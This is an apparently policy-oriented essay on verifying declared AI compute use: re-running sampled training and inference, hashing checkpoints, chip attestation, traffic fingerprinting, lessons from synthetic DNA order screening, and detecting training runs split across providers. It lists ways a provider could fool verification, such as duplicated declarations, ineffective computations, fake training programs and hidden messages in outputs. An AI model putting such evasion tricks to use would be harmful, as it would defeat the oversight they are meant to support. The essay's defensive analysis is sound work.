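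In an emergency, the authority could order the provider to switch off its clusters during an investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one estimate, stopping 100,000 H100s would cost the provider $4.8 million a day in lost rent. If the suspicion proved wrong after two weeks, the provider would have lost $67 million, and its customers would have lost two weeks of work. Some customers would probably move to another provider, perhaps in a country with no such checks.

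When asked about tenants who were said to have re-exported chips, Malaysia's minister wanted to see the shipping manifests first. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

But an authority that always waits for proof encourages providers to leave a modest gap between declared use and capacity every quarter. Baker and colleagues propose deterring this with partial penalties for ambiguous findings. That may work between states, which can retaliate without going to court, but a company would have good grounds to challenge a fine for something it only might have done. A penalty for refusing to cooperate or failing to keep required records would be easier to defend, because the authority could prove either without knowing what the chips had computed.

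## Testing the declared work by sampling and re-running it

A provider can fill a gap in its accounts with invented work. If 12,500 chips spent three months on a hidden training run, the provider could declare that the chips were summarising documents for a customer, and the chip-hours would add up. The most direct way to test such a claim is to re-run some of the declared work. A verifier picks small parts at random, runs them on other machines, and compares the results with the recorded ones.

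### The four steps

The provider or developer first has to commit to its records, so that it can't change them later without the verifier being able to tell. While a model trains, the developer saves the training data in the order it was used, the program with its settings, and regular copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. It keeps these files and sends the verifier only a hash of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

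The verifier then picks some of the records at random. The developer hands them over, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes. The verifier loads a checkpoint onto machines it trusts and trains the model on the recorded data up to the next checkpoint. If the result matches the developer's checkpoint within a tolerance, that stretch of training probably happened as declared. Inference is simpler to check, because the verifier only has to give the recorded questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

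The verifier has to sample from the provider's chip time rather than from a list of declared jobs, because a run missing from the list could never be sampled. For example, the verifier might ask what server 4,211 was doing at 3.20 on 9 March, and the provider would have to produce a matching record. If the provider answers that the server was idle, the verifier can check the power readings.

### From the first design to the first experiments

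*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed this kind of check for governments, building on an earlier technique for proving who had trained a model. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would record a hash of the part of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training history that leads to the hashed parameters. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could load an innocuous model just before each hash.

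For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. Ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 of them, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first half of a run doesn't show that the run went any further.

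The design also deals with a developer who declares ten small models but trains one large one in ten stages. Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters generated from a short declared number, called a seed. The verifier can generate the same parameters from the seed, and they won't match the starting parameters of a run that continued from an earlier one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested several such checks on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. They calculated the seed that sets the data order from the hashes of all the training data, so altering one document would change the whole order. That makes it very hard to arrange the data to produce a chosen result. They also found that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. A verifier can therefore tell a real checkpoint from an invented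 one by testing it on the data that supposedly came just before it. The verifier needed to test only 1% of the data, and the new tests took 1.3% as much compute as the training.

The tests exposed histories pieced together from two different runs, as well as made-up checkpoints. They couldn't detect secret extra data, because the verifier had no copy to test. Re-training the affected stretch detected it, even when the addition was only 5%. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would still go undetected. This is a serious gap for someone looking for a hidden flaw in a model, but a less serious one for someone checking compute, since a small addition uses little compute.

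The small scale is a bigger worry. By the usual formula, training their model took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 1.5 million times less than the European threshold. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the developer doesn't generate the data in a way that would help it fake a record. A verifier could perhaps also re-run samples of the model's attempts as ordinary inference.

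One design by Baker and colleagues leaves the chips unmodified. Physically secured machines re-run samples of the declared work, while separate sensors check whether that work accounts for everything the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the sensor part, using current measurements from a single H200.

### Why honest re-runs differ

The same computation can give slightly different results because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds that to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and the order of addition can depend on the chip model, the software and how many other requests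 the GPU is handling.

In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose its most likely word.

#### Comparing within a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues propose that the firm running the model use a seed that the verifier also knows. The verifier feeds the recorded answer through its own copy of the model and compares each token with the one that copy would have chosen. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the recorded token was from its copy's choice and averages the result over many tokens.

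They used this to detect a firm that secretly runs a version of the declared model compressed to 4-bit numbers. After 300 tokens, the compressed model's output looked more suspicious than the declared model's in over 99.9% of random pairings. This matters for compute declarations because a compressed model needs less chip time, and the provider could use the time saved for something else. Checking also takes less computing time than the original work, because the verifier can process the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster. For one of the models, smaller changes were harder to detect when honest firms used different kinds of chip, because their results already varied more.

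*IMMACULATE* (2026) compares the provider's results with an ideal run at full numerical precision. An honest provider's results should stay within a predictable distance of that run despite rounding errors, while those from a substituted model should fall well outside it. For training, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors grow as the re-run stretch gets longer. A verifier can keep the tolerance tight by checking short stretches, but the developer then has to calculate hashes more often, which slows training.

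#### Getting exactly the same result

Any tolerance for differences between the original and re-run results lets a provider cheat to some extent. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) warns that a provider could hide messages in the output, change the software, or process undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones. The alternative is to require identical results. Cankaya found that the GPU's rounding is predictable and that software simulating the GPU can reproduce it exactly.

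For training, the company Gensyn rewrote the basic operations so that every machine rounds in the same way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 1.61 billion parameters. The software adds numbers in one fixed order, which slows it somewhat, and treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's chips do. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. Anyone can replay a step of the original run on a single Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the published result.

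*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested exact replay on the fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit, and for the two smaller models the method changed accuracy by no more than 0.011 percentage points. A separate check raised no false alarms on 15,000 honest records, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.02%. That check didn't estimate how often the method would catch a cheater, and I don't think it should be used to infer that rate.

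*Verde* (2025) describes how to settle disputes over mismatched results. A client gives the same task to several firms, and if their answers differ, a referee works out which is wrong without repeating the whole task. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one firm is honest. Running every task twice would be far too expensive for a large provider, but a regulator could use a similar referee when a provider contests a failed sample.

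### How many samples are enough

The fictional provider with 100,000 H100s performs about 3.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up about 3.25% of its work. A random sample therefore misses the run 96.75% of the time. The chance of hitting it at least once in *n* samples is:

1 − 0.9675ⁿ

Checking 91 samples gives the verifier a 95% chance of exposing the run, provided that it judges every sample correctly. If half of the false records pass the comparison, each sample has a 1.6% chance of exposing the run, and the verifier needs 183 samples to reach 95%.

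| H100s owned | Share of work taken by a hidden 10²⁵ run | Samples for 95%, none missed | Samples for 95%, half missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32.5% | 8 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 3.25% | 91 | 183 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.325% | about 920 | about 1,840 |

Sampling works much better for large fleets than adding up capacity does. For a million chips, an error of five percentage points in utilisation could hide 38 such runs, while about 920 good samples would probably expose even one. But this assumes that every chip can be sampled, and a provider would naturally put its hidden run on any chips that were exempt. Shavit accepts that some would have to be exempt at first, because the same hardware also runs climate models and other work that leaves no training record.

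Checking more samples also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the comparison wrongly fails 1% of honest work, 183 samples have an 84% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At 0.02%, the chance is under 4%. The verifier can re-run a failed sample, which should resolve the mismatch if a temporary hardware fault caused it, but not if the record is false. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise a cheater could blame every failure on a malfunction.

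#### What the samples cost

Suppose all 91 samples fall on training runs like that of Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 million tokens in each step. One step takes 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 13 minutes on 128 H100s at 40% utilisation. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, as in OPEN-1B, the verifier has to re-run 100 steps for each sample, which takes 21 hours. It would finish all 91 in about 81 days, using 0.13% as many chips as the provider's cluster has.

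Storage could cost more. At 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes nearly 5 terabytes, and the full run would produce about 9,750 of them. At the disk price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for 2 terabytes, storing them all would cost $2.1 million, or 4% of the cost of renting the chips at $2 an hour. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would cut this to 0.4%, but the verifier would need ten times as much compute. Baker and colleagues' estimate of about 0.01% is for storing users' questions, which take up far less space. Cankaya thinks the whole system should add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

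### Work that passes but never happened

A matching result doesn't prove that the provider spent the declared compute on it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate the figure.

The simplest way to cheat this test is to declare the same work twice. A provider could summarise an archive once, claim to have done it twice, and use the hours declared for the second pass for a hidden run. Every sample would still re-run correctly. The verifier therefore has to search for repeated and nearly repeated records, and allow only a few of them.

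A provider could also submit a program with calculations that have no effect on the result, then leave them out when it runs the program itself. The verifier would get the same answer and credit the provider with too much compute. Baker and colleagues propose using software and AI models to search the code for useless steps, and checking whether the trained model performs as well as its declared compute suggests. They consider this the hardest of the three to prevent.

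The provider could also choose a task whose answers it can predict without running the large model. To counter this, the verifier can demand the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

A dishonest developer might instead write a fake training program. The program could simply copy finished parameters that the developer had hidden in the "training data", and the re-run would reproduce the expected checkpoint perfectly. Baker and colleagues would accept only programs with the structure of normal training:

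new parameters = old parameters + an update based on the gradients

The gradients show how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The verifier would run each part of the program in isolation and calculate the gradients by a second method. The developer could no longer overwrite the parameters directly, but it might still find a subtler trick. None of these defences is mathematically proven to work against every attack.

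### Keeping the models and data secret

The verifier can't re-run anything without the model, the data and the code, which are what developers most want to protect. Choi and colleagues assume that both sides trust the verifier with all three. That assumption may be acceptable when the verifier is a national regulator bound by secrecy laws, but it is much harder to meet between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists access to code as a major downside, because the code may become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

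Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides accept, with no connection to the outside world. The developer loads its files there, and the machines check them against the hashes and re-run the sample. Only the pass-or-fail result leaves the cluster.

But the two sides may not trust any single machine, so in Cankaya's design each brings its own. Both machines re-run the sample inside the monitored facility, and the system compares their results before releasing an answer in an agreed form. The verifier can trust its own machine's result, while the isolation and the controls on what leaves the facility prevent that machine from sending out the developer's secrets.

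A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it, could in principle replace the inspection site. Current versions are extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup plan until they mature.

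### Trusting the machine that signs the records

A hash only shows that a record hasn't changed since the provider submitted it. If the provider's own software made the record, it could have been false from the start. One solution is to have the chip vouch for what it is running, which is called attestation:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and publishes a certificate for checking the key's signatures.
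2. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware and the other software it loads.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The provider can't reuse an old answer, because the number is new each time.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the hashes against a list of approved software.

Shavit's scheme needs attestation to show that a chip is running the firmware that takes the snapshots. The chip must also block any return to older firmware that doesn't take them.

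Confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the provider, combines attestation with encryption. A developer can use attestation to confirm that a remote machine has loaded the agreed test program, and only then release the key to its files. This could protect the developer's secrets on the verifier's machines, but it can't by itself show that the other chips in the building were doing what the provider declared.

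Secure hardware is reliable only if its manufacturer can be trusted and the chip can resist a skilled attacker with physical access to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording traffic at the edge of the data centre. A device on the cables would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the provider a copy of what the device sends, so the provider could confirm that it contained only hashes.

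The verifier would later pick some of the hashes and ask the provider to show what work produced that traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 such challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The device wouldn't stop a hidden training run, but it would make the finished model difficult to send out over the network. Someone could still take the model out on a disk, so the building needs guards and inspections too.

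### What could be used now

| Technique | State in late 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing checkpoints, data and settings | Possible with ordinary software | A duty to save the records and submit the hashes |
| Spot checks on the output of openly available models | Possible; Karvonen and colleagues have released a tool | Known seeds, or a setting without random choices |
| Exact replay of training | Works in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters | Trials on runs that use thousands of chips |
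| Re-running confidential work | Designs for use between rivals | A secure inspection site |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | A design; Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months | A working device and a guarded building |
| Snapshots signed by the chips | Attestation exists on some chips | New firmware, and replacements for chips that can't support it |
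| Zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs | Too slow in the systems that Karvonen and colleagues cite | Much faster proofs |

A national regulator could start with the first two rows and a secure room of its own. It could require developers to submit hashes during every large run, and re-run samples only when other evidence raised suspicion. Even if the regulator couldn't yet re-run anything that large, the developer would have to commit to an account of the run early, without knowing which tests the regulator might have later.

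Developers have a commercial reason to build some of this themselves. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Such proof would help a company detect tampering by its own staff, and Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype.

The largest gap is between these tests and a real cluster. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a plan for a 16-H100 demonstrator that outside experts would try to fool. The company says the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips remains unsolved.

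## What the screening of synthetic DNA orders has shown

Cloud providers have little practice in checking customers on a government's behalf, but DNA sellers, which make DNA to order, have done something similar since the 2000s. A customer sends in a sequence, the string of letters that specifies a piece of DNA, and the seller builds the molecule and ships it. Most customers want the DNA for medicine or ordinary research, but someone could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Sellers try to recognise such orders, and researchers have tested them by sending fake ones.

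### How a seller screens an order

The seller's software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee looks more closely at the order and the customer. American guidance advises the seller to ask the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, who oversees the safe handling of such material, whether the customer has a legitimate need for it. The seller then ships or refuses the order.

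*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that DNA is an unusually good thing to check. Any laboratory might order pipettes, whatever it plans to do, but a DNA sequence can show directly whether a customer wants part of the smallpox virus or a harmless fluorescent protein. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds some of the projects they recommend.

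Checking customers costs more than comparing sequences, which is cheap because free software exists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would cost 7 to 20% of the order price.

### Two decades of voluntary checks

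*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of synthetic DNA orders back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In the mid-2000s, private developers wrote screening software that sellers could choose to use.

US law dealt mainly with finished agents. It keeps a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers, shows that its facilities are safe and has its staff vetted. Epstein and colleagues explain that in 2006 these rules also covered genetic material that could directly produce a listed virus, but not material that would still need substantial laboratory work.

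In 2010 the US health department published voluntary guidance on checking sequences and customers. Several of the largest sellers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a more detailed protocol. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), the consortium's members agreed to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to government laboratories, universities and other institutions doing legitimate research. *Safety by design* noted that, in early 2023, no government required any of this.

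### The test of October 2023

That October, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 sellers by ordering parts of the genetic material for the 1918 influenza virus and for ricin, a poison. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), a comment in *Nature Communications*, describes the test. The team's invented customer had no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit that had no laboratory. Law enforcement knew about the orders, and US officials had approved the countries involved.

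A seller that followed the American guidance should have recognised the material, but 36 of the 38 sellers shipped it. Of the 25 sellers outside the consortium, 24 shipped it. The paper doesn't label the other 13, but by elimination they appear to be consortium members, and 12 of them shipped it. Only one of the 36 asked for a biosafety officer's approval, and only for the ricin order. Together, the deliveries contained more than enough material to make the complete virus, though the team did not make it.

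The test could not separate sellers that missed the hazard from sellers that saw it and shipped anyway, so it does not show that the software failed at 36 companies. Several consortium members told the team afterwards that they had detected the hazard but shipped because each part was legal and harmless by itself, and they could not see what the customer had bought elsewhere. Some added that if they demanded proof of authorisation for legal orders, customers would go to less careful competitors. Edison and colleagues, who report these replies, want the law changed, and a seller with poor software would also have reason to blame the law.

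The sellers' response to the follow-up is harder to excuse. Law enforcement was supposed to discuss the earlier results with them. Several weeks after those conversations should have taken place, the team sent new orders to eight American firms outside the consortium and made no attempt to hide what the orders contained. All eight firms shipped them without verifying the customer's identity or asking for authorisation.

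The test is three years old, and some firms have since promised better software. IFP acknowledges that researchers "hotly debated" the method of a published test of this kind, but says that several unpublished studies, made with industry and government involvement, support the general finding. Outsiders can't check those studies, and IFP's authors worked on one of them.

#### Blaming the software or the law

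An early account of the test, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, blamed "nearly all DNA synthesis screening practices" then in use. The 2026 comment mostly blames the law instead. Select agent rules cover the whole virus but not its parts, so a seller with perfect screening software may still legally ship a part to anyone. Edison and colleagues conclude that screening remains ineffective "regardless of accuracy".

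This fits what the consortium members said, but it can't explain the whole result, because the seller that queried ricin shipped the influenza material without comment. Changing the law would give sellers a reason to act on what they detect, but would not by itself improve their detection.

France offers some evidence that a legal duty works. It regulates certain parts of listed agents, and violators face criminal liability. Edison and colleagues report that after sellers learned of this in 2024, more of those that serve French researchers adopted screening tools, including firms that had earlier turned down free ones. They call this a natural experiment but give no figures. The French rule would not have covered the test orders either.

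### The American rules since 2024

The White House made a first attempt at compulsory standards soon after these results. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office, dates the framework to 29 April 2024. The framework told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from sellers that met certain standards. Sellers themselves declared that they met the standards. IFP reports that later tests contradicted some of these declarations.

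The framework was to take effect in two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The first, due on 26 April 2025, required sellers to screen orders and verify customers whose orders raised a flag. The second, due in October 2026, would have required ways to detect several small orders that together formed a hazard. The framework remained in place when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. But on 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

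They took 18 months. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes several improvements:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of hazards, verify screening software and test sellers.
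- Sellers must check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A laboratory that buys from an uncertified seller can lose its funding at once and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The policy still applies only to customers with federal funding. *A risk-based framework* puts privately funded work at an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. A seller whose customers are all privately funded has little reason to pay for screening, although NTI expects some sellers with both kinds of customer to screen everyone.

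*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Science*, collects other reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary checks to verified ones, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much in so little time. Kevin Esvelt, who led the MIT test, thinks orders split among sellers could still get through. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that there are other ways to get a dangerous pathogen.

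#### The bill in Congress

A statute could cover the private customers too. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), bill S.3741, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States, wherever the seller is. Senators Cotton (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced it on 29 January 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on screening orders and customers. A company that broke them, or lied about its compliance, could be fined up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

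The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which was introduced on 31 August and referred to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). By mid-November neither bill had passed, and NTI was urging lawmakers to merge the two and enact the combined bill early in the next Congress. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

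Several of the large sellers have endorsed legislation for the whole American market, so the delay is not due to their resistance. They already pay for screening and want their competitors to pay as well. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, also called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. According to IFP, its signatories include the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) says this industry support creates political momentum, but lists among the risks regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

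### How to close the remaining gaps

#### Covering every seller, and parts as well as wholes

California is considering its own requirement, Assembly Bill 1864, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws. Even a national law would not cover sellers in other countries. IFP counts roughly 200 sellers of gene-length DNA, 25% of them in the United States and 33% in China.

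IFP nevertheless argues that 80% coverage would be enough to reduce the risk substantially, because a buyer who can't tell which sellers screen may not dare to order. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter for finding stolen cars. Where LoJack came into use, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The argument depends on secrecy, and the November 2026 policy works against secrecy because customers need to know which sellers are certified, and the same information shows them which are not.

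Edison and colleagues propose a new, more lightly regulated category of select agent to cover parts. A researcher would log in to a government website, enter the sequences needed and give the purpose or an existing approval. The website would issue a digital certificate, which the seller's software would check before accepting the order. They believe the health secretary could introduce this for the viruses on the department's list without a new law. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt argues that sellers should ship hazardous sequences only to researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved.

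#### Shared screening and shared records

No seller can tell from its own records that a customer has divided an order among several companies. New software doesn't solve this, but it can help when all the parts are in one order. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that a tool from Ben-Gurion University checks an order as a whole instead of piece by piece, and made no mistakes on its test data.

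To do that, sellers have to compare orders without showing one another their customers' research. SecureDNA, a free screening system based in Switzerland that Esvelt helped to found, uses cryptography to let a seller check an order against the list without revealing the order. Edison and colleagues suggest extending such a system to track regulated parts across companies and borders. S.3741 would require sellers to send privacy-protected information about suspicious orders to a central mechanism for finding divided orders. According to IFP, work on an industry clearinghouse has begun but is far from finished.

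Chinese sellers would have to take part eventually. They hold an estimated 40% of the world market, and the MIT test did not include them.

ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes earlier guidance under which everyone who handles hazardous sequences records each transfer. If investigators later find a suspicious laboratory, they can search those records for what it bought. This only works if sellers keep the records long enough, since a buyer can spread orders over years.

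#### Unannounced test orders

S.3741 would have auditors send false orders at random intervals. If a seller catches all of 29 such orders, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one hazardous order in ten, because a seller that missed one in ten would have only a 5% chance of catching them all (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At $210 each, 29 orders cost about $6,100, and testing all 200 sellers would cost $1.2 million plus staff time.

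The figure holds only for orders like those in the test, so auditors have to keep varying the orders. The auditors also need legal protection, and their test orders must never combine into something dangerous. Under the bill, a seller that fails the test would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification.

### From DNA orders to rented chips

Almost any customer might want to rent an H100, so it is more like a pipette than a DNA sequence. Other differences favour the cloud provider.

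| | DNA order | Large compute rental |
|---|---|---|
| What the gatekeeper looks for | Matches with a list of known hazards | Size and type of work; no list of hazardous computations exists |
| Typical price | $70 to $210 for a gene | About $17 million for 4,000 H100s over 90 days, at $2 per chip-hour |
| Time for checks | Until the order ships | The whole run, often months |
| If a problem appears late | The seller can't take the DNA back | The provider can cut off access |
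| Customers | Many laboratories, each with small orders | Few with enough chips for a leading model |

The price difference makes customer checks much easier to afford. A provider could spend $50,000 investigating the owners of a company that wants 4,000 H100s, which would be 0.3% of the rent. But refusing the company would lose the provider $17 million, whereas a DNA seller that turns away a suspicious order loses perhaps $200. If competition could discourage DNA sellers from asking questions, voluntary checks by cloud providers look even less promising.

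A duty on every provider therefore seems necessary, but a condition on federal research money would be the wrong way to impose it, because private companies pay for the largest training runs. A condition on access to chips would work better, and the November 2026 export rule already includes one. Hopkins similarly expects foreign DNA sellers to adopt American standards to keep American customers. IFP mentions a German seller that has already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

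Uncertainty about what a provider checks would probably deter AI developers less than it deters DNA buyers. A developer negotiates a large cluster over weeks, often with a company it has dealt with for years, and could learn what that provider checks, whereas a DNA buyer may know a seller only through its website.

#### What a provider does when it finds something

The consortium members that recognised the test orders shipped them anyway, because no rule prohibited it. A cloud provider that noticed an undeclared training run today would often be in the same position, since American law imposes no general duty to report it. Before investing in better detection, legislators would have to decide what a provider must do when it finds such a run.

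Discovering a violation would leave more options with compute than with DNA. If a provider discovers on day 30 of a 90-day run that a customer is using its 4,000 H100s for undeclared training, it has 60 days left to question the customer and, if necessary, suspend access. Suspension may not end the run, though. The developer can save its latest checkpoint and continue with another provider, just as a refused buyer of DNA can try another seller, unless the second company learns why the first one stopped serving them.

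#### Regulating parts without a list

A government can list fragments of a hazardous DNA sequence because each still resembles the whole, but a tenth of a training run looks like any other computing job of that size. The nearest equivalent to listing fragments would be a lower reporting threshold. To catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP divided among ten providers, the authority would need reports of jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 330 H100s can do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Many ordinary companies rent that many, and a developer could respond to the lower threshold by using twenty providers.

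Requiring permission for all those jobs would be excessive. Light registration, like the new category Edison and colleagues propose, would be more proportionate. Scrutiny would follow only when someone pools the registrations and finds that they belong together.

SecureDNA's method of private comparison doesn't transfer directly either, since providers have no hazard list to compare with, but the certificates might transfer. A developer that notified the authority of a run could receive a certificate stating the permitted compute, and the provider would check it before releasing the chips. Every provider would have to deduct the compute it supplies from the same certificate, or the developer could use the full allowance at each one.

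Even with DNA, agreeing on what to screen for has been slow. IFP complains that no government has issued a detailed standard, so sellers check orders against different databases. A voluntary consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences to fill the gap. NIST's new list may help, but the delay shows the risk of leaving the definition of a reportable training run until later, as the US proposal of January 2024 did.

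Screening lists also go out of date. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which some AI-redesigned proteins evaded screening software in computer tests. Companies had issued fixes before the study was published. Workload classifiers will also need regular updates.

#### Keeping records and testing providers

The new DNA policy calls for keeping records for eight years, much longer than the two years after an account closes in the American proposal for cloud providers. A DNA record also contains the exact sequence, whereas a cloud provider would have to keep measurements in addition to its bills.

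Storage is not an obstacle. If a provider saved nine readings per second from each of 4,000 chips, as Rahman and Tajdari did in their experiments, 90 days would produce about 2.8 × 10¹¹ readings. At four bytes each, they would fit on a 2-terabyte disk costing $90.

Test purchases would be a particularly good way to test providers' customer checks. An authority could set up a company with a concealed owner, apply for 4,000 H100s and see what the provider asks. It would not need to rent any chips, but its company would have to be much more convincing than the MIT team's invented customer. Testing whether the provider notices training under a false label is more expensive, because someone has to run the training, and one day on 4,000 chips costs as much as 900 DNA orders at the top price.

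Large customers are also so few that a provider might suspect any newcomer of being an auditor. This suspicion would do no harm if it made the provider check newcomers properly, but the provider's checks on established customers would remain untested. The authority might therefore ask a trusted developer to mislabel a job on purpose, with a written guarantee against prosecution.

#### Customers with their own machines

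Neither DNA synthesis companies nor cloud providers see work that customers do on their own equipment. Some laboratories now own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site. The November 2026 policy requires these machines to block any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall objects that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require them to.

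IFP thinks adding such controls now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and a rule for new chips would leave those as they are, although they would matter less as faster chips replaced them.

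## Finding training runs split across several providers

A cloud provider can check what its customers declare, but only for its own chips. If a developer splits a training run among several providers, or moves it from one to the next, the run may stay below the reporting threshold at each one, so that no provider reports it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the crime of splitting bank transactions to avoid a report. DNA sellers have the same problem when a customer splits an order among them.

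The EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold applies to the model, however many firms supplied the chips. A developer that splits a large run across several providers and doesn't report it still breaks the law, but no single provider's records would show that the run had crossed the threshold.

### Three allotments of 12 million TPP

The American export rule of November 2026 offers a convenient size for an example. Its limit of 12 million aggregate TPP is about 758 H100s, by the count in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they perform:

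758 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.40 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just under the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The near match is a coincidence, because the two laws have different aims. With slightly higher utilisation, 43%, the same chips would pass the threshold within the year. The chip model makes little difference, because TPP measures speed. For example, 333 of the newer B200s have about the same TPP and could do about as much work.

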